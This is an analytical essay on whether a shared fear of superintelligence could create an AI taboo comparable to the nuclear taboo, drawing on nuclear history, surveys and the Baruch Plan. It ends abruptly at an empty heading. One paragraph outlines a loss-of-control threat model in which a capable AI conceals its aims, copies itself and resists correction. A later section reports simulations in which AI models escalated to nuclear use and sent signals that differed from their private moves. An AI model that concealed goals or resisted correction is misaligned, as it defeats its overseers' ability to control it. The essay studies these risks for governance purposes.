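# Could a Shared Understanding of Superintelligence Risk Create an AI Taboo Like the Nuclear Taboo?

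## What the nuclear taboo is and what an AI taboo would forbid

The nuclear taboo is the widely held belief that a state must not be the first to use nuclear weapons, whatever military advantage it would gain. No state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and nuclear powers have since accepted stalemate or defeat against opponents who had none. Some researchers and campaigners now want governments to make artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, similarly off limits. No AI taboo exists yet. If one formed, it would be a norm under which people treat building superintelligence, or using it in certain ways, as illegitimate. Whether a shared understanding of the danger could create such a norm depends a good deal on what the nuclear taboo is and on which of several different acts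 the AI taboo would forbid.

### Norm, taboo and deterrence

A norm is a shared expectation about what behaviour is right or wrong. A taboo is a stronger kind of norm, attached to an act that people regard as dangerous to themselves or their society and tend to rule out without weighing it. Both definitions follow the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999). Deterrence differs from both because it is restraint based on fear of the other side's response, and a deterred government may see nothing wrong with the act.

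A historian could use any of the three to explain why the United States did not use a nuclear weapon in the 1991 Gulf War, when it led a coalition that drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but no nuclear weapons. US and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons, and a small warhead fired at massed troops in the desert would have killed soldiers but few civilians. Yet President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons.

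Fear of retaliation does not explain well why Bush held back, because Iraq could not reply in kind and the threat of a nuclear confrontation with the Soviet Union had faded. On a norm account, he held back because of the political consequences: allies would recoil and the coalition might break up. A senior army planner said, "You lose the moral high ground if you use one of those stupid things." An official can reason this way without having any moral objection to nuclear weapons. On a taboo account, officials hardly got as far as weighing the option. When the defence secretary asked about nuclear options, Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that."

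Another explanation is that the coalition could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald concedes this, and also that the war never became desperate enough to test the taboo hard. She replies that the Pentagon had good conventional alternatives and saw nuclear weapons as an extreme resort partly because of decades of stigma. This seems right, but it makes the taboo hard to disprove, since almost any military reason for restraint can then be attributed to earlier stigma. Her main claim is more modest and easier to accept. She argues that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation for non-use since 1945, alongside deterrence and circumstance.

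In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on first use, which consists of people's beliefs about non-use rather than the record of non-use itself. The word "taboo" is justified because the act is prohibited, people associate it with danger, and they expect awful or uncertain consequences if anyone breaks the rule. The nuclear taboo also has a bright line, a boundary clear enough that everyone can see when someone has crossed it, even with a very small nuclear weapon.

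The nuclear powers have never accepted a general law against using nuclear weapons, and the taboo leaves them free to own the weapons and prepare to fire them. The taboo also exists partly because people think it does. American leaders were already using the word in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use. Tannenwald (2021) acknowledges in *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* that some scholars still prefer to speak only of a tradition, because they think leaders have mainly worried about setting a bad precedent. Not every leader has to believe that using the weapons is wrong. On Tannenwald's reading, Richard Nixon probably did not think it wrong to use them in Vietnam, but he faced a public and a bureaucracy that did. A president who doubted the dangers of superintelligence could, in principle, still face an AI taboo.

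### Superintelligence and the three dangers

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI and might follow soon after it. (The US government uses "Super Intelligence" differently, as an official name for all AI.) Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to build superintelligence: humans could lose control of the AI, one state could come to dominate the rest, or the race itself could provoke a war.

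Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can stop or correct it any longer. The argument for expecting this starts with training, which rewards an AI for what it does. Many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so developers cannot tell from good behaviour which goal they have instilled, and the AI may behave differently outside training. Whatever the goal, more resources will usually help achieve it and a shutdown will usually hinder it, so a sufficiently capable system has reason to conceal its aims, copy itself elsewhere and resist correction. Even a system that is not hostile might take the resources humans live on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance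 to an outcome as bad as human extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

Not everyone accepts this. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses, too, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Their reply rebuts the argument from inconceivability but doesn't show that loss of control is likely. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI would improve itself explosively. Others suggest that a superintelligence might reason its way to good values, though that assumes intelligence leads to moral insight and that the system would act on it. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) objects on political grounds that technology "prophets" are promoting a story in which superintelligence is inevitable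 and only they can keep humanity safe from it. Doubt about how likely loss of control is may matter less for a taboo than it seems, because people can shun an act whose consequences are uncertain if some of the possibilities are bad enough.

Domination by one state is a danger even if the AI works exactly as intended. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a state might use AI to find its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that works, and so deprive them of their nuclear deterrent. That state would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcome on all others and keep it in place. Fearon also doubts this, and expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

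War could come before anyone has built superintelligence. States have fought to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, and a government that expected a rival to gain one through AI might attack the rival's data centres. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each enter a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have less reason to start a preventive war over it. This complicates the idea of a taboo, because convincing governments of superintelligence's power could make them more dangerous to each other, unless they come to believe at the same time that they could lose control of it. Fear of a rival's victory is a reason to hurry as well as a reason to stop. Fear of losing control points more steadily towards restraint, although some have argued that it also justifies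 racing, because whoever had a comfortable lead could slow down for safety work.

### Four possible prohibitions

The broadest candidate for an AI taboo is a ban on building superintelligence at all. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) asks governments for this in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement asking for a slightly weaker ban. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), this ban would lapse once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public firmly supported going ahead. Such a condition is awkward for a taboo, because nobody who holds the nuclear taboo thinks first use will become acceptable once experts agree.

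A ban on building superintelligence resembles a ban on possessing nuclear weapons, which has a mixed record. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up the right to acquire them, while five kept theirs pending disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, makes no such exception. *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* (MacDonald, 2022) reports that 86 countries had signed it by March 2022, none of which had nuclear weapons. Exempting the leading powers from a superintelligence ban would defeat its purpose, since they are closest to building it. A pause by one leading country would not achieve much either. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

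A narrower ban would cover AI that improves itself without human direction. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from the ordinary use of AI to assist human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If people let such a process run as fast as it could, they think the likely result is loss of control. This ban also looks more like a limit on acquiring a weapon than a limit on firing one, because it concerns what developers do inside their own laboratories. Its weak point is that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, so it would be hard to say when human direction had ended.

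A ban on letting AI decide on major military action, above all a nuclear launch, would be closer to the existing taboo because it governs how states fight. Several governments have given assurances of this kind. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear power would keep to them, because the Soviet "dead hand" system set a precedent for automating the launch decision and a weaker state that is losing ground might want something similar. Some evidence also suggests that AI models would not automatically share the human taboo. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. One model, GPT-5.2, tried to confine its strikes to military targets but never expressed horror at them. These figures are not a forecast, since nobody dies in a game and newer models may play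 differently. Still, a state could not assume that an AI given the launch decision would be as reluctant as people are to use nuclear weapons.

The closest match to the taboo on nuclear first use is a ban on using superintelligence to subdue other states. Like the nuclear taboo, it would allow possession but condemn a particular use. However, there might be no explosion to mark the moment of use. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which leaves rivals at one state's mercy, from a lesser dominance that leaves their nuclear deterrent intact, and a government could move gradually from this dominance to a monopoly. A ban on use would also have nobody to bind if the developers had lost control, so people who mainly fear that outcome want to forbid building superintelligence at all, even though such a ban is harder to keep.

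### Why private knowledge is not enough

Each of these taboos would require mutual understanding between two governments, not just fear on both sides. Mutual understanding exists when each government believes the danger is real, knows that the other believes it too, and knows that the other knows this.

Suppose leaders in Washington and Beijing have each privately concluded that superintelligence could escape control. If Washington doesn't know what Beijing thinks, it has to plan for a rival that isn't afraid, so it keeps building. Beijing sees this, concludes that Washington isn't afraid, and keeps building too. Now suppose each learns, perhaps from spies, that the other is afraid, but neither knows the other has learned this. Washington will reason that Beijing still thinks Washington is unafraid, and that Beijing will therefore race in self-defence, so Washington races as well. Both sides'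 fear has to be out in the open before either has grounds to expect restraint from the other.

Something like the first of these situations may already exist. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that American-linked actors have constructed almost all of the story that China is determined to reach superintelligence first, and they warn that China may start racing if the story takes hold. But an American official looking for evidence of the story can find some. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment.

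Private belief that superintelligence might destroy civilisation has not stopped many people at the leading AI companies from working on it, according to Roberto Tallarita's *Why would anyone build it?* (2026). Tallarita finds similar reasoning among the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in AI development because he believes it would happen without him.

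During the Cold War, the nuclear taboo reinforced an understanding between American and Soviet leaders that neither would use nuclear weapons early in a conflict or at low levels of tension. Tannenwald thinks this made their standoff more stable. She is less sure that the taboo does the same for India and Pakistan, because their leaders have less arms control to build on and Pakistan has a history of nuclear threats. A similar understanding about AI might not hold, even if both sides fully shared it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that, without a way to check what the other was doing, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

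### From belief to compliance

For an AI taboo to restrain anyone, five things would have to happen. First, the governments and companies that could build superintelligence would have to share the belief that the danger is real, and know that they share it. Second, that belief would have to turn into stigma, so that people regard the forbidden act as discreditable and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes it. Third, the stigma would have to change incentives, as it did in 1991 when American planners feared for their coalition, so that anyone considering the act would expect to lose more in allies, votes or staff than they would gain. Fourth, governments with those incentives would have to reach an agreement that defines what is forbidden. Fifth, the parties would have to comply with the agreement even when one of them could gain by breaking it.

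The stigma against nuclear weapons led to arms control treaties and nuclear-free zones, which in turn strengthened it. The taboo took hold without any general agreement not to use the weapons. A taboo on using superintelligence against other states might develop in the same way, but a taboo on building it probably could not, because a laboratory can train an AI in secret and each government would want some proof that the others had stopped.

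## How the nuclear taboo formed and how strong it is

There was no nuclear taboo in August 1945. Most American leaders regarded the atomic bombings as a continuation of the air war that had already burned down much of urban Japan. The firebombing of Tokyo on 10 March killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, and the Hiroshima bomb immediately killed 70,000 to 80,000. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the new weapon had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons of modern war". About 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the bombings approved of them. A few scientists and officials had doubts, but Tannenwald finds that the burden of proof was on them.

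### How nuclear weapons became a separate category

Weapons that help win a war normally become accepted, and the US Air Force planned to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities again in the next war. Poison gas offered a different precedent. Armies had used it in the First World War but mostly avoided it in the Second. In the Franck report of June 1945, some of the scientists who worked on the bomb suggested that public opinion might one day rule out atomic weapons in the same way. When news of radiation deaths arrived from Japan, the War Department played down the evidence, apparently because officials feared the comparison with gas. Tannenwald describes the next fifteen years as a contest between the two precedents.

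President Harry Truman's early decisions set the bomb apart from other weapons. In 1946 he placed it in the custody of a civilian commission instead of the armed forces, and only the president could order its use. At the United Nations, the General Assembly's first resolution called for the elimination of atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator who drafted that phrase, had mainly been thinking of biological weapons. In 1948 a UN commission used the phrase to define a category, weapons of mass destruction, that put atomic bombs alongside poison gas and germs. The category remained in use even though the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed.

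The Soviet Union pushed in the same direction for selfish reasons. It had the larger army and the United States relied more on nuclear weapons, so a ban on using them would have weakened Moscow less. The communist-led World Peace Council started a "ban the bomb" petition in 1950 that, by Tannenwald's account, 500 million people signed. American officials called Soviet disarmament proposals propaganda, with some justification. But both governments wanted to look moral, so they kept attending disarmament talks, which kept the bomb's legitimacy in question.

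A mass movement followed the hydrogen bomb tests of the mid-1950s, which scattered radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists had already found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Protesters marched, petitioned and sailed into test zones. People had thought of the bomb as a very large explosive, but the protesters made it seem more like a poison. From the mid-1950s, polls showed that most Americans favoured a no-first-use policy, well before most of their leaders would consider one.

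The US government resisted the emerging taboo. In October 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower's administration resolved to treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and in December 1954 NATO adopted plans to use small ones first against a Soviet conventional attack. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, campaigned for years against what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional arms. His campaign failed, and by May 1957 he was telling colleagues that world opinion would not accept nuclear weapons in local wars and that the United States would be seen as Germany had been if it used them. Eisenhower remarked in 1958 that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but not as powerful as world opinion. Neither man had come to share the taboo, but both had concluded that defying it would be too damaging.

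After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the norm gradually became part of policy. Newly independent states had by then gained a majority in the General Assembly, and from 1961 they passed resolutions equating nuclear use with crimes against humanity. American officials felt they had to show progress. A 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use when it joined the agreement making Latin America a nuclear-free zone. In 1974 it gave up its programme of "peaceful" nuclear explosions for industry, partly because arms control officials thought the programme made such explosions look normal. In 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

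The United States opposed the taboo for much of the period when it was forming, so the taboo was not a rule that the strongest state designed for its own convenience. But circumstances outside campaigners' control also helped. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, which gave the norm time to become established, and the superpowers reached a stalemate in which a rule against first use suited both. Tannenwald also allows for luck, suggesting that the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

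### What leaders said when they could have used the bomb

The Korean War was the first real test. By the end of 1950, China had entered the war and American forces faced possible defeat. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb a year earlier and could do little harm to the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military reasons for holding back. They had few bombs and wanted them for Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and a disappointing result might make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official also warned that the weapon had acquired "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Truman later said, "I could not bring myself to order the slaughter of 25,000,000." Dean Rusk, then a senior diplomat, recalled that an all-out war on Chinese cities would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain".

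Truman and Rusk were speaking years later, and people tend to remember their own motives as better than they were. The complaints of officers who had wanted to use the bomb are better evidence, because these officers had no reason to invent moral objections that stood in their way. General K. D. Nichols, who promoted nuclear weapons inside the Pentagon, complained that many Americans opposed their use "for idealistic, moral, or other reasons". General James Gavin thought there had been worthwhile targets in 1950 but that the country had lacked the "moral courage" to hit them.

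When Eisenhower took over the Korean War in 1953, he wanted atomic weapons to be an option again. National Security Council minutes record that he agreed with Dulles that the "tabu" on them "would have to be destroyed", though Dulles conceded that, given world opinion at the time, "we could not use an A-bomb". Yet in May the council approved a contingency plan for atomic attacks on China if peace talks collapsed. China agreed to terms within weeks. Tannenwald therefore claims only that the emerging taboo prevented a casual resort to the bomb and allowed time for other things to happen. This seems about right, since the taboo might well have broken if the talks had failed.

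Vietnam is a harder case to explain without a norm. *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) points out that the United States dropped more bombs there in three years than on all of Europe in the Second World War, and still lost. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply mattered "very little, if at all". Officials did worry that using nuclear weapons could bring China into the war, and that fighting China might then require more of them. However, the Joint Chiefs and Eisenhower thought that risk was small. In February 1965, Eisenhower advised Johnson to use nuclear weapons if necessary should China intervene, and not to feel bound by the "gentleman's agreement" of the Korean War.

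Johnson's officials had moved a long way from that. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in November 1964 that he could not imagine a case for considering nuclear weapons, and insisted decades later that their use had been "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". A White House memo of 1967 listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last, described in the memo as "virtually unthinkable", was to devastate part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons. In early 1968, with marines under siege at Khe Sanh, the American commander in Vietnam set up a secret group to study nuclear options, but Washington shut it down for fear of a leak.

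Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, a research organisation close to the US military, met the same opposition. In 1965 he described to State Department planners a hypothetical weapon in which a nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles, so that the target suffered only conventional damage. They opposed it, even when he changed the scenario so that the explosion took place in the United States. Cohen concluded that the taboo applied to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, regardless of where it exploded or what effects it had.

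President Richard Nixon had fewer scruples about nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on its main supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Tannenwald thinks he would probably have used small nuclear weapons if he could have kept them secret, as he did the bombing of Cambodia. If so, other people's belief in the taboo restrained him only because he couldn't hide a nuclear strike from them.

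By the Gulf War of 1991, there was little left to argue about over using nuclear weapons, and Colin Powell did not even want to think about them. Tannenwald notes the uncomfortable side effect that stigmatizing one class of weapon can make very destructive conventional bombing look acceptable by comparison.

### Deterrence, tradition and focal points

Deterrence explains much of this history, but mainly after the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union could retaliate. It doesn't explain American restraint in Korea or Vietnam, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan rather than use nuclear weapons. It also doesn't easily explain why non-nuclear states attacked nuclear-armed ones. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation* (Paul 1995) lists five such cases, including China's intervention in Korea, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in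 1982. The attackers may have counted on a norm against nuclear use to protect them. But Argentina, for example, may also have reasoned that no government would use nuclear weapons over the Falklands even without such a norm.

Some scholars, including Paul and the political scientist Scott Sagan, call non-use a tradition rather than a taboo. In his 2009 book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul argued that states hold back out of prudence, largely to protect their reputation but also to avoid setting a precedent. Tannenwald objects that leaders talked about an obligation not to use the weapons. She also finds little sign in the Korean War records that anyone worried about showing the world that the weapons were usable. Such worries grew in the 1960s, when more countries seemed likely to get the bomb, so the tradition account explains the later Cold War better than the taboo's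 beginnings.

The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling offered a different explanation. He argued that the limit on nuclear use is a focal point, an outcome that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. Two enemies in a limited war cannot easily negotiate how much force is too much. Each can recognize "no nuclear weapons" as a limit and expect the other to recognize it too, whereas "only small ones" invites a dispute over what counts as small. This explanation does not require anyone to feel revulsion at nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts much of it but denies that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was obvious from the start. Dulles's long effort to have nuclear weapons treated as conventional ones supports her view.

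These accounts predict different behavior. If deterrence alone explained non-use, leaders would talk about retaliation and would use the weapons where retaliation was impossible. If non-use were a tradition, they would talk about precedents and reputation. If it were a focal point, they should defend the line against nuclear use even from harmless exceptions, whatever they felt about the bomb. If it were a taboo, some people should refuse to discuss the option or say "we don't do that", and others should complain about the refusal.

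The record contains all of these, and some of the best stories fit more than one account. Cohen's audience behaved as both Schelling and Tannenwald would predict. I think the strongest evidence for conviction would be restraint that nobody else could see, and there is some. McNamara and Rusk privately committed never to recommend first use of nuclear weapons while official policy threatened it. Their secret commitments could not have helped two enemies coordinate, because a limit that works that way has to be visible to both. But this is evidence about only two men, who also had practical objections to the weapons.

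### What surveys of the public show

If ordinary people felt a deep revulsion at nuclear use, they should reject it even when it works better than the alternative. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) by giving a national sample of Americans a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria and the president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. Among respondents told that both options had a 90% chance of working, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. Among those told that the conventional option had only a 45% chance, about half did. Those who still objected mostly feared setting a precedent, which is closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

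Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which moved the 1945 decision into a hypothetical modern war. Respondents read that an invasion of Iran had stalled and that pressing on to Tehran would cost about 20,000 American soldiers' lives. The alternative was to drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill two million. Nearly 60% said they would approve of the deadlier strike if the president ordered it.

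Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), and found that many people in all four countries would back a nuclear strike that offered a military advantage. Russians may be more reluctant. *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, 2023) found that they were clearly more averse to nuclear than to conventional strikes in an imagined war with NATO.

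These results seriously weaken the idea that the public treats the taboo as absolute. They also show that a president who broke it might be popular at home, at least for a while. But they don't show that leaders would break it. Respondents spend a few minutes on a scenario in which the bomb is guaranteed to work and the war to end, and no president gets such guarantees. Leaders also answer to allies, officials and generals, who had more to do with the restraint of 1950 and 1991 than the average voter did. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined Cold War war games played by American policymakers and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. War games are also hypothetical, but the players were the sort of people who would have advised a real president.

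### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

An AI adviser might lack this reluctance. Kenneth Payne of King's College London examined the possibility in *AI Arms and Influence*, which found that 95% of simulated crises involved tactical nuclear use. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

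Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The only game in which neither side used them was a 40-turn contest between two copies of GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 escalated severely and the accident rule then raised the escalation to the maximum.

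GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer.

The models treated the line between conventional and nuclear weapons as an important threshold, but they crossed it anyway and were truly cautious only about total war. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a focal point would be enough. A conspicuous limit restrains two players only if each expects the other to stop there, and the models mostly did not expect that. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

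Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that people feel when they picture a nuclear war, and that much Cold War writing in their training data treats small nuclear weapons as usable. He also raises the possibility that the human taboo is more fragile than it looks, because nobody has seen it face enough pressure. The set-up probably encouraged aggression too, since some prompts told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and the games rewarded winning. No humans played the same scenarios, so we can't tell from the 95% figure how much more aggressive the models are than people would be. But Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison for a US-China crisis and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

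Payne says that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions, but they could matter as advisers. In the Johnson administration, an official who seriously analysed nuclear options for Vietnam risked his career, and the taboo was strong partly because such analysis rarely reached the president. An AI system asked to list every option would not face that risk. If it routinely presented a small nuclear strike as one choice among several, with estimated advantages and disadvantages, it would bring back the kind of calculation that the taboo had discouraged, even if a human made every decision.

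### Whether the taboo is eroding

Russia has strained the norm most visibly. It dropped the Soviet pledge of no first use in 1993, when its conventional forces were weak, and in 2000 it said it might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, its threats became more explicit. Statement's *Are Europeans Facing the Breaking of the Nuclear Taboo* reports that Russia moved tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus in the summer of 2023, and that Sergei Karaganov, an adviser linked to the Kremlin, has named Germany, Britain and the Polish city of Poznań as possible targets.

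No nuclear strike followed the crisis of autumn 2022, when Ukraine routed Russian troops near Kharkiv, but it is hard to say how much credit the taboo deserves. The essay *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* disputes both reassuring explanations, that Moscow was bluffing and that the taboo held. Historians can study Eisenhower's decisions through the minutes of his meetings. Until similar records emerge from Moscow, Russia's restraint in Ukraine is consistent with a taboo, fear of the Western response, or a judgement that the weapons would not have helped much.

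The agreements around the taboo have held up less well than the record of non-use. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped deployed warheads at 1,550, according to RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, like the two before it. Nuclear testing could also return. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes American allegations of secret tests, which the international monitoring body has not backed. It also describes a Russian promise of "reciprocal measures" if the United States resumes testing.

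None of this makes first use legitimate. New START limited how many weapons each side deployed but did not address when it could use them. Still, the taboo has drawn support from such agreements, because they gave other states regular occasions to demand that nuclear powers justify themselves and reflected a shared view that the weapons existed to deter. With fewer agreements, the norm depends more on what individual leaders believe.

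Well before 2026, Tannenwald argued in her essay for Tannenwald and Acton's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age* that the norms of deterrence, non-use and non-proliferation were all under stress and that states were making nuclear weapons respectable again in their security policies. She saw a particular danger in smaller, more accurate warheads. Their defenders consider them more ethical because they would kill fewer civilians, which makes them easier to justify and therefore easier to use. They also blur the line between nuclear and conventional arms, on which both the taboo and Schelling's focal point depend.

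### Whether the taboo could survive a violation

Sagan's distinction between a tradition and a taboo matters when someone violates the norm. A violation easily disrupts a tradition, because each side's restraint depends on the other's, but people can go on holding a taboo after someone breaks it. Tannenwald gives the example of the sexual abuse scandals in the Catholic Church, which did not make the abuse of children more acceptable.

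She doesn't think the nuclear taboo is very robust. A nuclear strike would be public, and the small society of states has few ways to contain the damage to a norm. Much would depend on who used the weapon and why. If terrorists or an isolated regime did, other governments could treat it as an outrage, which might strengthen the taboo. The taboo would have much more trouble surviving deliberate use by a major power, particularly if the strike achieved its goal. People would then ask whether that country's survival had been at stake, whether it had tried everything else and how many civilians had died, and their answers could become a list of acceptable exceptions.

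The victim's response would affect the taboo as much as the attack itself. A nuclear reply might restore the fear of retaliation, but it would also treat nuclear weapons as a legitimate instrument of war. Deterrence and the taboo usually support each other, but here they would conflict. Tannenwald sees strong reasons for the United States to respond to a rogue attacker without nuclear weapons. She notes that its conventional strength would make this easier, though a country with weaker conventional forces would find it harder.

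## When shared fear changed nuclear policy and when it did not

Unlike the nuclear taboo, a ban on building superintelligence would probably need a formal agreement between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated several times to limit weapons that frightened them both. They failed in 1946 and partly succeeded in 1963, 1968, 1972 and 1987. People feared nuclear war throughout, so fear alone cannot explain why the later attempts went better.

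### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, before the first atomic bomb was built, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and start talks on "international control", meaning joint regulation of atomic weapons and of the science and materials behind them. He warned that there would otherwise be an arms race. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951, he mainly left the impression that he might be a security risk.

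After Hiroshima, Bohr's idea became official American policy within months. In March 1946, a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a detailed plan for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would never be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its own bombs in the final stage. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the drafters sincerely believed this could work. Such a radical proposal got a hearing because the public feared atomic war, had just lived through a terrible conventional war, and respected the scientists.

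President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the scheme at the United Nations. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the delegates on 14 June 1946 (Williams, 2005). He had also toughened the scheme so that no country could veto the punishment of violators, which might include atomic attack, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead.

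Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal five days later. Under it, every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any stocks. By the middle of the year both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

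The American and Soviet governments both knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but they did not share the same fear. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think Stalin was not very afraid of the bomb or an arms race, and was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945. In Washington, many officials dreaded atomic war in general but felt sure the United States would win any arms race. A popular joke held that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

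Soviet officials also had good reason to see the plan as a way of keeping them behind. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND conclude that Moscow rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected that any international authority would in practice be American.

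A fairer offer might not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have satisfied both sides, because one thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet plants. The Soviets had reason to worry about this, since several American generals wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, started from much the same premise as Bohr, that an uncontrolled arms race would end in catastrophe, but he concluded that the United States should threaten war.

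### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

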